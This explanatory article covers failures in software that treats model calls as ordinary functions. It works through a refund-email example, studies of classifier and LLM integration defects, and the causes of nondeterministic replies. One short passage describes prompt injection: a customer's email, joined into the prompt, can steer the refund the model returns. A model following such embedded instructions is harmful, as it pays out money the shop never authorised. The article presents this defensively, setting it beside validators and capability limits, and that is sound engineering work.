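# Failures in software that treats AI model calls as ordinary functions

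## What does code assume about a function that a model call does not provide?

A function is a named piece of code that other code can use without anyone looking inside it. The calling code passes in values, called arguments, and gets back a result, called the return value. Most software consists of functions that call other functions, and programmers now send some of those calls to a machine-learning model instead. A *model call* is a request that a program sends to a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or to a classifier, which labels its input. The term also covers the reply that the program uses.

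In source code, a model call can look exactly like any other function call. BigQuery, Google's database service for large data sets, lets programmers call a model from SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A programmer gives AI.CLASSIFY a column of text and a list of categories, and it returns a category for each row. Google Cloud's *The AI.CLASSIFY function* lists sorting support emails by topic as one use. Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function* describes a related function that uses a model to process a condition written in plain language and returns true or false. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same substitution inside agents, which are programs where a model chooses actions in a loop until a task is done. A model extracts the user's intent where older software used a parser, and picks the next tool where older software used a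 dispatcher.

A model call resembles an ordinary function call only in syntax. *Mode of interaction*, by the developers of Google's app-building toolkit Flutter, calls it "a mistake" to think of a request to a language model as a function call, and advises treating the reply like something a user typed in.

### The contract of an ordinary function

A function's *contract* is what its caller may rely on: the type of value it returns, how it behaves, and how it reports errors. The term comes from Meyer, whose *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) illustrates it with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it across the city within four hours. The courier need not deal with parcels that are too heavy or unpaid, and the client need not supervise the delivery.

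Meyer's *precondition* states what the calling code (the client) must ensure before the call, and the *postcondition* states what the function (the supplier) must deliver. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function, so someone can find the faulty code and fix it.

Meyer therefore rejected the defensive programming that textbooks of the time recommended. It meant adding checks everywhere, even redundant ones. He argued that every extra check is more software that can itself fail, and that a precise contract makes redundant checks unnecessary. Most everyday code follows his advice without any theory behind it. For example, hardly any programmer checks whether a square-root function has returned a number.

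The contract also covers failure, which Meyer defines as an execution that cannot fulfil the contract. A function in that position may try another strategy. If it has none, it should leave its data in a consistent state and report the failure to its caller. Meyer found a textbook square-root routine that broke this rule. When given a negative number, it printed a message and returned normally, so the calling code carried on with a worthless value.

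### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit. The model generates a refund amount such as 49.99 in the same way, and nothing in the process looks the figure up in a shop's records unless a programmer has connected the model to them.

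The drawing step is *sampling*, and a number, the *temperature*, controls how adventurous it is. As Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The tutorial *Temperature* illustrates this with the words "The cat sat on the". At a temperature of 0.8, "mat" has a probability of 52%, "floor" 25% and "couch" 13%, and three other words share the rest. Halving the temperature to 0.4 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "mat" to about 76%. Doubling it to 1.6 takes square roots instead of squares, which lowers "mat" to about 34%. Even at 0.4, about one draw in four gives a word other than "mat", and a reply of a few hundred tokens involves a few hundred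 draws.

Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. The differences come from how providers run their models. Many callers also cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic returns an error when a program sets a temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. In August 2026 it also removed the setting from the methods for calling models in its Python library, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Some OpenAI models have a similar restriction. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes the error returned for a temperature of 0.1.

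Model calls also limit the length of their input and output. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can refer to while it generates a reply. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, or more than three million English characters, and can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output. Programs often set a much lower cap on the reply to save money. A reply that reaches its cap stops there, possibly halfway through a number. The model cannot use anything the program leaves out of the window, such as a customer's order history.

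### What a classifier returns

A classifier returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. The AI_CLASSIFY function in Ververica's *AI SQL Functions*, part of a commercial data-processing engine, returns both a category and a confidence value, while Google's AI.CLASSIFY returns only the category, as a string. Some classifiers are small models trained on one set of labels, but AI.CLASSIFY passes the text and the list of labels to a general language model.

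By default, AI.CLASSIFY puts every input in exactly one category. If the categories are "Billing", "Shipping" and "Product Quality", it assigns one of them even to a job application. Google Cloud suggests adding an "Other" category for such cases. Any confidence score is also a model output. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that nine labels in ten are correct only if someone has compared the scores with the right answers on similar inputs and found that they match.

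### A refund function with no checks

Suppose that a shop wants to handle its customer email automatically. A function takes the text of an email and returns a category, an order number and a refund amount. Other code files the email under its category and pays the refund. The programmer asks for the reply in JSON, a common text format for labelled fields, and writes the shortest version that works:

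```
 1  function read_email(text):
 2      prompt = "Reply in JSON with category, order_number"
 3               + " and refund_amount for this email: " + text
 4      reply = call_model("shop-model", prompt)
 5      return parse_json(reply)
 6
 7  for each email in inbox:
 8      result = read_email(email.text)
 9      file_under(result.category, email)
10      if result.category == "refund":
11          pay(result.order_number, result.refund_amount)
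```

The code depends on five assumptions that the model call does not support, though a reviewer who took `read_email` for an ordinary function would find little to object to.

Line 8 relies on the same input giving the same output, because the loop takes one reply there as the answer for that email. The software samples the tokens, so a second call on the same email may return a different category or amount. A caller can sometimes make the sampling repeatable with a seed, a number that fixes where the random sequence starts, but Cohere's *Predictable outputs*, a guide to one service that offers this, warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Microsoft told users of COPILOT, an Excel function that ran a model call inside a spreadsheet cell, that results might differ on recalculation and that they should use ordinary formulas for anything that had to be accurate or reproducible.

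*The return value has the declared type.* Line 5 assumes the reply is JSON and passes it to a parser, code that turns text into data fields. The prompt asks for JSON, but that doesn't guarantee the model will return it. The reply may open with a friendly sentence, leave out a field, or give the category as "Refund request" where line 10 compares it with "refund". UW PLSE's *How To Work With LLMs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026), a guide from a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes this habit of prompting, calling and parsing, and shows several layouts that a model can return for one simple request for a factorial function. Providers now sell features that force replies into a required format, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain a wrong answer.

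*Code assumes that a wrong result raises an error.* Line 11 pays whatever the model returns. An ordinary lookup function raises an error when an order does not exist, because it has a table of orders to search. A model can generate a plausible order number for an email that contains none, and the reply is marked as a success, like a correct one. The provider's error codes cover problems such as an exhausted quota or an unavailable model, not whether the answer is true.

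*Behaviour changes only when the caller upgrades.* An ordinary library is stored with the program and stays the same until someone installs a new version. The model behind line 4 runs on the provider's machines, and "shop-model" may be an *alias*, a name whose underlying model the provider can change. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If a caller of AI.CLASSIFY does not name a model, BigQuery picks one for each query, weighing cost against quality.

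*Code assumes that arguments are data and never commands.* Line 3 joins the shop's instructions and the customer's words into a single string, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A customer can therefore write an email that steers the refund, which is a case of *prompt injection*.

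Some ordinary functions break these rules too. A random-number generator is supposed to vary, and an online currency service can change overnight. But programmers can usually write down what such a function does guarantee, for instance that the random number lies between 0 and 1, and rely on that. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models typically lack any such specification. Nobody can state in advance whether a model will give a correct answer in a particular format for a particular input, and it is impractical to define the limits of what a given model can do.

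Meyer argued against redundant checks on the assumption that someone could hold the called function to its postcondition. But when `read_email` returns the wrong amount, no line of the model contains the bug. Weng and colleagues state formally that a model call's postcondition is never guaranteed by construction and holds only where the surrounding program checks it. On that view, a program that relies on the postcondition needs the checks that Meyer wanted programmers to leave out.

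### Loud and silent failures

The harm from a broken assumption depends heavily on whether anyone notices. A *loud* failure stops the program or produces an error, while a *silent* failure lets the program carry on with a bad value. This distinction is older than language models. The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie sorted failures into signaled and unsignaled ones in lecture slides on dependable systems. Most of the shop's assumptions can fail either way.

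| Assumption | Loud breach in the refund code | Silent breach in the refund code |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | None; each reply looks valid on its own | A second run over the same inbox pays a different amount |
| Declared type | The reply opens with a greeting and line 5 crashes | The category reads "Refund request", line 10 finds no match, and the customer gets nothing |
| Wrong results raise errors | The order number matches no order, so the payment system refuses | The order number belongs to another customer, and the payment goes through |
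| Change only on upgrade | The provider retires the model and line 4 returns an error | The alias leads to a new model that sorts more complaints as refunds |
| Arguments are data | Rare; the customer's text happens to spoil the JSON | The customer's wording raises the refund |

Broken assumptions that cause a visible error are a nuisance, but they tend to show up quickly. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail with a "not found" error, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Microsoft withdrew the COPILOT function from Excel on September 14, 2026, and cells that use it now show a #NAME? error once they recalculate. Until then, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, they keep their old answers, which spreadsheet owners may not realize.

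Code around the call can also hide a failure. If the model behind AI.CLASSIFY is unavailable for some row, the function returns NULL, the database's mark for a missing value, and moves on. A setting limits the share of rows that may fail before the whole query does, but its default is 1.0, so the query normally completes unless every row fails. If the shop then selects the rows whose category equals "refund", the list omits the emails that failed, because in SQL a comparison with NULL is never true. Any refund requests among them go unanswered. Meyer's square-root routine had the same fault. Lowering the limit to 0.05 makes the query stop with an error once more than 5% of its rows have failed.

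No such setting exists for wrong answers, so the programmer has to write a *validator*, ordinary code that checks a reply before the program uses it. In the refund code, it would go just before line 11 and confirm that the order exists, that it belongs to the sender, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. A reply that fails the check stops the payment, so the error no longer goes unnoticed.

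Weng and colleagues rank the ways of imposing such a rule by what can break it. If the shop only writes "never refund more than the price" in the prompt, the rule is *prompt-only*, and a model error or a hostile email can break it. If code makes the comparison, the rule is *code-checked* and fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest kind is *capability-bound*, where the program has no way to break the rule. For example, the shop could give this program a payment account that cannot send back more than the original charge, whatever amount reaches line 11.

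## How common are these defects in real software?

The refund function is an invented example, but researchers have found the same faults in real programs. Some read the source code of many applications, which shows how many contain a flaw. Others collected the bug reports that developers and users post online, which show the problems people noticed. Neither method measures how often a model call goes wrong in daily use, and the figures can seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

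### Programs that call ready-made classifiers

Google and Amazon sell online access to models that label images, transcribe speech or classify the mood of a text. *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu et al., 2021) examined 360 open-source applications that use these services, 120 each for vision, speech and language. Many projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, are toys, so the researchers reviewed about 1,200 to find enough that address a real problem and process the model's input or output.

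The services were so new that developers had filed hardly any bug reports about them. Wan and colleagues therefore inspected every call in the applications' August 1, 2020 versions. When a call looked wrong, they ran all or part of the application and compared the result with that of a better way of using the service. They found at least one misuse in 69% of the applications and sorted the misuses into eight *anti-patterns*, or recurring mistakes.

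| Anti-pattern | Consequence | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the wrong service for the task | Wrong or missing results | 6 of 52 applications that read text in images, 5 of 57 that label images, 4 of 86 that judge mood |
| Misreading the output | Wrong results | 24 of 62 that use Google's sentiment service |
| Sending input without checking its format or size | Crash | 206 of 360 |
| Waiting on a slow service meant for long recordings | Delay | 7 of 9 that use Google's version of it |
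| Making calls one by one that could run in parallel | Delay | 18 of 20 that send one input to several services |
| Making calls that the program could skip | Delay and cost | 15 of 60 that turn text into speech, 3 of 120 vision applications |
| Sending images in needlessly high resolution | Delay | 106 of 120 vision applications |
| Sending many very short inputs | Cost | 6 cases |

The mistakes counted in the 69% vary widely in severity. The most common, found in 206 applications, is sending a file without checking it or handling the error returned if the service rejects it. Several others only waste time or money. Two mistakes, calling the wrong service and misreading the output, produce a wrong result with no error. They affect at most 39 applications, or 11% of the sample. Wan and colleagues call them accuracy bugs. Ordinary testing seldom exposes them, and developers who notice the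 poor results may blame the model when the mistake is in their own code.

Automatic-Door, which opens or closes a door after checking a face, has a bug that is easy to notice. It sends camera pictures to an Amazon service that accepts images of up to 5 MB, without checking their size. With a high-resolution camera, the application might not work at all.

Whats-In-Your-Fridge suggests recipes based on a photo of the inside of a fridge. It calls a service that describes the image as a whole, although the same provider offers another that labels every object in it. The program therefore misses most of the food, but it raises no error because the call succeeds and the recipe code still runs.

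JournalBot reads a user's journal and offers encouragement when the mood is low. Reduced to its core, the code is:

```
sentiment = analyze_sentiment(journal_entry)
if sentiment.score < 0:
    show_encouraging_message()
```

The service returns a score, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, and a magnitude, which starts at 0, has no upper limit, and measures how strong the emotion is. Google told programmers in its documentation to use both and to treat a text as neutral when either is small, for instance when the score is within 0.15 of zero. JournalBot uses only the score, so an entry about doing the laundry that scores −0.05 would bring up a message of comfort. The code looks normal because the score is a number, as documented, and comparing it with zero is natural.

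The developers of JournalBot confirmed the bug. Wan and colleagues wrote a checker for it that reads source code without running it and tracks whether a program ever uses both numbers. The checker flagged 37% of 975 Python applications that call the service. The researchers reviewed 30 of the flagged programs by hand and found one false alarm.

### Branching on labels and scores

A program that calls the right service must still turn the reply into a decision. Liu, Wan and colleagues, in *Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications*, studied how 77 open-source applications do this with six services from Google and Amazon. In 63 of them, the code compares the labels in the reply with lists of words the programmer wrote. The other 14 check which range a sentiment score falls into.

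One of the 63, Aander-ETL, sorts sightseeing photos. In simplified form:

```
labels = detect_labels(photo)
if any of labels is in ["Landmark", "Sculpture"]:
    category = "landmark"
else if any of labels is in ["Building", "Estate", "Mansion"]:
    category = "building"
else if any of labels is in ["Person", "Lady"]:
    category = "person"
```

The code compares words letter by letter, without regard to meaning. If the service labels a statue "Monument" or a portrait "Man", the label is right, but neither word is in a list, so no branch runs and the photo gets no category. A broader label can cause a worse error by putting the photo in the wrong category. For example, a famous cathedral is both a landmark and a building, and the code miscategorizes the photo if the service returns only "Building". A test of the model's accuracy would not catch these failures because the labels are correct.

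Such mismatches are easy to produce because the lists are short. Google's image classifier can return more than 10,000 labels, but no application in the study checks for more than 54 of them, and the average list has 4.7 words. The programmer has to guess which labels the service will return, and these can change when the provider retrains its model.

The order of the labels also matters. The services rank labels by confidence, and Liu and colleagues found that 80% of the applications that pick one category out of several go down the ranking and stop at the first match. One of these sorts photos of waste into things to recycle, compost or donate. If the service labels a photo of a shirt "Jacket", the application still chooses "donate", but the label "Paper" makes it choose "recycle". If the service returns both "Shirt" and "Paper", the result depends on which it ranks higher, and a tiny shift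 in confidence can reverse their order.

The remaining 20% check their own lists in a fixed order, as the sightseeing program does. It checks for landmarks first, so it classifies a portrait with a small sculpture in the background as a landmark even if the service ranked "Person" far above "Sculpture".

None of the 77 applications required a minimum confidence before acting on a label. The confidence scores mattered only for ranking the labels, so a label at 51% counted as much as one at 99%. Where the scores are reliable, a minimum would filter out some weak guesses.

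Programs that do use thresholds have other problems. FoodDelivery reads restaurant reviews and treats a sentiment score below 0.3 as negative, one above 0.6 as positive and anything in between as neutral. Reviews with scores of 0.29 and 0.31 get different labels, although the difference may be meaningless. The cut-offs also don't suit Google's scale, where zero is the middle and a score of 0.25 leans positive.

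### Repairing the reply or retraining the model

*Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents SmartGear, one of two tools that grew out of this work. SmartGear is a layer between the service and the application. While the program runs, it looks for replies that are wrong or do not match what the code expects, and converts them. In tests on open-source applications, it detected 70% of the incompatible replies and prevented 67% of the potential failures.

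The other tool, ChameleonAPI, changes the model instead of the reply. Liu and colleagues wrote a parser that analyzes an application's source code to find which labels lead to which decision, and in what order the code checks them. ChameleonAPI then builds a *loss function*, the formula used in training to measure how bad each of a model's errors is. Unlike an ordinary loss function, which penalizes every wrong label, this one penalizes only errors that would change the application's decision. For the waste sorter, mistaking a shirt for a jacket carries no penalty, but mistaking it for paper carries a large one. Retraining took at most 24 minutes on one graphics card and required no changes to the application's code.

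Across 57 applications, the retrained models made 50% fewer wrong decisions than the commercial services and 43% fewer than a baseline that picks the best of those services. This is a large gain for a fix that requires no work from the application's developer, but more than half of the baseline's wrong decisions remained. The method also requires control of the model, and a developer who rents a classifier gets the same one as every other customer unless the provider offers to retrain it. SmartGear doesn't require this control because it works on the reply after the provider returns it.

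### Programs built on language models

For programs that call language models, the closest counterpart is a study by Shao and colleagues, including Chengcheng Wan, who also worked on the classifier studies. They examined 100 GitHub projects that combine a language model with a *vector database*, which stores passages of text with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program finds the passages closest to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Most of the projects answer questions about documents, plan tasks or chat, and 82% use a GPT model from OpenAI.

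The researchers counted a fault as an integration defect only if developers could ease it by changing how the parts of the program work together, which excluded mistakes that only a better model could prevent. They confirmed 320 defects from more than 3,000 issue reports, the public complaints and requests that users file with a project. They then searched all 100 applications for similar defects, which took about eight person-months. In the versions of May 22, 2024, they found a total of 546 defects in 18 patterns. Of the 100 applications, 77 had more than three types of defect, and all had at least one defect in the code that writes prompts and handles replies.

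| Defect pattern | Applications (of 100) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text exceeds the context limit | 85 | Robby-chatbot puts the whole text of a PDF into the prompt |
| No check on the format of the input | 83 | PDF-ChatBot treats a scanned document as an empty file |
| Prompt lacks information or clear instructions | 77 | ChatIQ, asked about a meeting, adds agenda items that the invitation does not mention |
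| Database lookup finds the wrong passages | 45 | ChatDocs returns cooking recipes for climate change, because both mention temperature |
| Program loses track of the conversation | 44 | PDF-ChatBot names a document's author, then later replies that it has no such information |
| Reply contains unneeded text | 36 | LLMChat, asked who wrote Harry Potter, adds paragraphs on plot and characters |
| Reply has a format that the next step cannot use | 26 | babyAGI's task list comes back in a different order |
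| Poor error handling | 10 | Chatchat has no code for a lost internet connection |

The 83% without an input check follows from how language models accept text. They take any string that is short enough, so a caller who sends something useless gets an answer instead of an error. When PDF-ChatBot finds no text in a scanned page, the model still replies, without any text from the page. Auto-GPT, an agent, lacked a similar check, but its failure produced an error. It assumed that every text file used UTF-8 encoding and stopped when it met a file in an older one.

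These figures cover defects that a test can trigger. The researchers published a library called Hydrangea, which has a test for each defect, so others can reproduce the failures. But the 83 applications without an input check may not all have failed in actual use, since someone who only uploads clean PDFs will never see the problem.

The 85% figure for the context limit is probably the most outdated. Quivr, for example, sent the entire chat history with every question, which exceeded a limit of 4,096 tokens after three or four exchanges. The program then cut off part of the text and carried on. Shao and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to rate answers from Robby-chatbot, which had the same defect, and the volunteers were dissatisfied with about 63% of the answers. One of the researchers' test cases, *Le Petit Prince*, has more than 15,000 words, which was too long in 2024 but would fit many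 times over into a window of a million tokens.

Larger windows do not remove the bug, because a program that never measures its prompt will overflow any window if the documents or conversations grow long enough. Shao and colleagues also warn that models become less accurate on very long input. An obvious repair is to keep only recent exchanges, which they demonstrate on Robby-chatbot with a queue that drops the oldest messages.

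Some of the defects destroy data without warning. Webui, a chat program, gave each stored document a numerical key based only on its topic labels, so a new document with the same topics as an old one overwrote it. Users would discover the loss only when they asked about the missing document. The fix was to compute the key from both the topics and the abstract. Eight of the 100 applications had this kind of conflict.

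### Why bug reports give a different picture

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected bugs that developers had already reported or fixed. They reviewed 4,341 posts and pieces of code about agents and kept 1,268. Most came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, and most of the rest from GitHub. Annotators labelled each bug by type, cause and effect.

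Crashes were the most common effect, at 60.6% on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub. The program finished but gave an incorrect output in 16.6% and 14.9% of cases, respectively. *Parsing bugs*, where a program cannot read the model's reply, made up 3.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 0.5% (a single bug) on GitHub. Shao and colleagues found output in an unusable format in 26% of applications, which seems hard to reconcile with those low rates.

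Much of the gap arises because the 26% is a share of applications, and one application can have many defects. The 100 projects had 546 defects in total. If each of the 26 affected applications is counted as having one unusable-output defect, these make up about 5% of the total, which is close to the 3.6% on Stack Overflow.

Defect counts also depend on what people report. A crash stops the programmer's work and produces an error message to paste into a question. A wrong refund does neither, and the shop may hear about it from an annoyed customer or not at all. Suppose a group of programs contains 50 flaws that cause crashes and 50 that silently return wrong values. If developers report 60% of the crashes and 10% of the wrong values, the public record will hold 30 crashes and 5 wrong values. Crashes will then make up about 86% of the reported flaws, though they are only half of the actual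 ones.

The reporting rates are unknown, but several findings suggest that the bias exists. Wan and colleagues found hundreds of cases of misuse in programs whose issue trackers contained almost no reports of it. Shao and colleagues studied 546 defects, of which users had reported 320. Researchers found the other 226 only by looking for them. Some of those had probably never caused a failure, and others may have gone unnoticed.

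Islam and colleagues classify a bug as a *silent fail* when an agent does not do its task and leaves no record of the failure. These make up 1.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 5.6% on GitHub. The category excludes cases where an agent gives a wrong answer, ignores a tool it should have used, forgets the conversation or stops halfway through a reply, though these failures also produce no error. Including them brings the share to about 23% on Stack Overflow and 22% on GitHub, even though such failures are easy to miss.

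The researchers' selection criteria have a similar effect. They dropped posts that gave too little detail, and on GitHub they took closed issues and changes that programmers had marked as fixes, so a bug had to be noticed, described and usually solved to enter the sample. Islam and colleagues suggest that parsing bugs are less common on GitHub because developers tend to meet them while first building a program and ask about them on Stack Overflow, whereas the fixes recorded on GitHub come from programs that already work.

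Many of the crashes have little to do with models. Logic errors are the largest type on both sites, at 22.6% and 30.2%, followed by configuration mistakes and problems with outside libraries. Conflicting or missing requirements caused about 62% of the library problems. Agent frameworks change so quickly that different parts of a program often need incompatible versions. LlamaIndex, for example, released more than 140 versions in 2024. A program that won't start because of a version conflict has not yet called a model, so a model's reply cannot have caused the failure.

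The 60.6% therefore doesn't show that model calls usually fail with a visible error, because it covers agent software as a whole and is based on the questions its developers ask. The inspections by Wan and colleagues and Shao and colleagues are a better guide to how many programs are vulnerable to a bad reply. However, the inspectors decide what counts as a defect, and a missing check may matter little in a program whose input never varies. All of these samples also come from public forums and open-source code, and commercial software may be better tested or may keep its failures private.

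### Systems with several agents

Newer programs often split a job among several agents. One might plan, another search and a third write the answer. The reply of one model call becomes the input of the next, so a bad reply can affect several later calls before anyone sees it.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues filed before November 16, 2025 in 21 popular multi-agent projects. They used a language model to select the issues about several agents working together, checked its selections by hand, and kept 944. In an earlier trial on 500 issues, the model and human readers agreed about 90% of the time.

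The largest group, at 22.0%, concerned the order in which agents run and how they hand over work. In some of these issues an agent failed to pass a task back, and in others a chain of agents stopped after the first one or looped endlessly. Problems with memory and shared information came next, at 14.7%, such as agents that could not see what an earlier agent had stored. Another 13.2% were feature requests rather than defects.

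Only 29 issues (3.1%) fall under *output*, which covers incomplete, inconsistent or badly formatted results. In one, the final answer had stray backticks, the marks programmers put around code. Format problems also appear under other headings. Agents sent each other malformed messages in 12 issues, models returned the wrong type of object in another 12, and replies broke the data format that an outside service required in 10. With the 10 badly formatted final answers, that makes 44 issues, just under 5% of the total. This share is again small and close to the figures for single programs, although the three samples differ in almost everything else.

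A type error occurred in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, when a manager agent tried to delegate work by calling a tool. The tool's schema, which describes the fields and types it accepts, asked for text, but the manager sent a structured object with several fields. The tool rejected the call, which made the error visible, and the developer who reported it proposed that agents exchange messages in a fixed JSON format. If the tool had converted the object to text instead, the next agent would have received a jumble of field names and brackets and might well have tried to act on it.

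The gap between counting reports and inspecting code is wider for security defects than for formatting defects. Rehman and colleagues found only three security issues among the 944. Shao and colleagues inspected code and found that 10 of the 19 applications that could run system commands failed to protect one user's data from another. People often report vulnerabilities privately, so public issue trackers undercount them.

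Output issues were also the least likely to have a solution that the researchers could identify, at 24.1% compared with 76.9% for documentation issues. The 24.1% represents seven of only 29 issues, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a wrong or incomplete answer is harder to fix than a missing manual page, because the developer first has to find out which agent, prompt or model call produced it.

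Developers often have trouble reproducing the failure, as in 27 of 128 issues that remained unsolved. In Agno, another agent framework, users reported that an error in handing a task to a team member appeared only occasionally and varied between versions. It took a long investigation to trace the fault to a model object that several agents were sharing.

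## Why does the same call give different answers, and how do teams test for it?

The same model call can return different text each time, so a developer who cannot reproduce a failure may be looking for a bug in code that works. Some of this variation is deliberate and comes from sampling. The rest persists at a temperature of zero, where identical requests should produce identical text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds intentional and unintentional non-determinism.

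Sampling usually has the larger effect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests that repeated the same prompts many times. At temperature zero, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text.

Chauvin and colleagues recorded unintended variation directly. For two weeks in August 2025, they sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" and logged the probabilities it gave for the next token. The model computes these probabilities before sampling, so they should have been constant, but each one fluctuated around an average.

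### How other users' traffic changes a reply

The cause was still in dispute in 2023, when *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* listed floating-point arithmetic, unreliable calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) and the internal design of some models as candidate explanations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the number of requests a server handles at once.

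The explanation starts with rounding. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of the additions decides which digits get lost:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab added up the same eight numbers 10,000 times in shuffled order and got 102 different totals. The true total is zero.

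A model computes each token's score from very long sums, so the order of addition matters there too. That order depends on how the GPU divides the work among its cores. With many requests to process, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When there are too few requests to keep every core busy, the software splits one sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals, so the result is rounded slightly differently.

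Providers process requests in groups, called *batches*, to use the hardware more efficiently. A busy server forms large batches and a quiet one forms small batches. The traffic from other customers therefore sets the batch size, which affects the order of the additions and so changes the last digits of the scores. No text passes from one customer's request to another's.

The lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. This is evidence against an older theory that replies vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return the same replies, but a customer can't see or control the other requests.

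A change in the last digits usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, because one token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are almost tied, the change can swap their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. The lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

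The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Standard software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces at another moment. The lab's replacement uses a fixed piece size, for example 256 terms, so the same sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this *batch-invariant* software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

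The lab's method is slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with the standard software and 55 seconds with the lab's first version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% slower than the standard software. The lab had put little effort into optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

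A newer test found a smaller slowdown. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B on one GPU and sent it requests from eight senders at once. With batch invariance off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts. With it on, the text did not vary in any of the 350 replies, and the run took 18% longer. Nothing else changed between the runs, so this is strong evidence for the lab's explanation.

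Even then, the guarantee covers only one kind of hardware. When Suzuki moved the system to a different GPU model, 30 of 650 identical prompts got a different verdict. Only people who run the model themselves can use this remedy, because customers of a hosted service don't control the provider's software.

### How much replies vary in practice

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy in the best run was 5 to 15 percentage points above accuracy in the worst. GPT-4o, given college mathematics questions with five worked examples, chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and its full text varied between runs on every question. The researchers also ran Llama 3 8B on their own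 GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and those runs gave repeatable results.

Suzuki tested newer models on a task closer to office work. Each prompt contained one requirement and public US regulatory documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to reply "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial services five times a day on two days. The services offered seven models through two routes each. None of the 14 returned the same text every time, and 12 changed at least one verdict.

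One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Cannot determine" three times, "Satisfied" once and "Not satisfied" once. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" replies cited different studies in the same document.

| Model and route | Verdict changed (of 70 prompts, one day) | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
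|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these figures mix the two kinds of variation. Eight of the 14 services rejected a temperature of zero, and four Google services accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, tested through two services, ran at zero, so its rows come closest to showing unintended variation alone. Its text varied far more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's, although both offered the same version with the same settings. The difference in verdicts, four against none, is small enough to be chance.

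Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject a temperature setting, and Verma (2026) reports in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5 do too.

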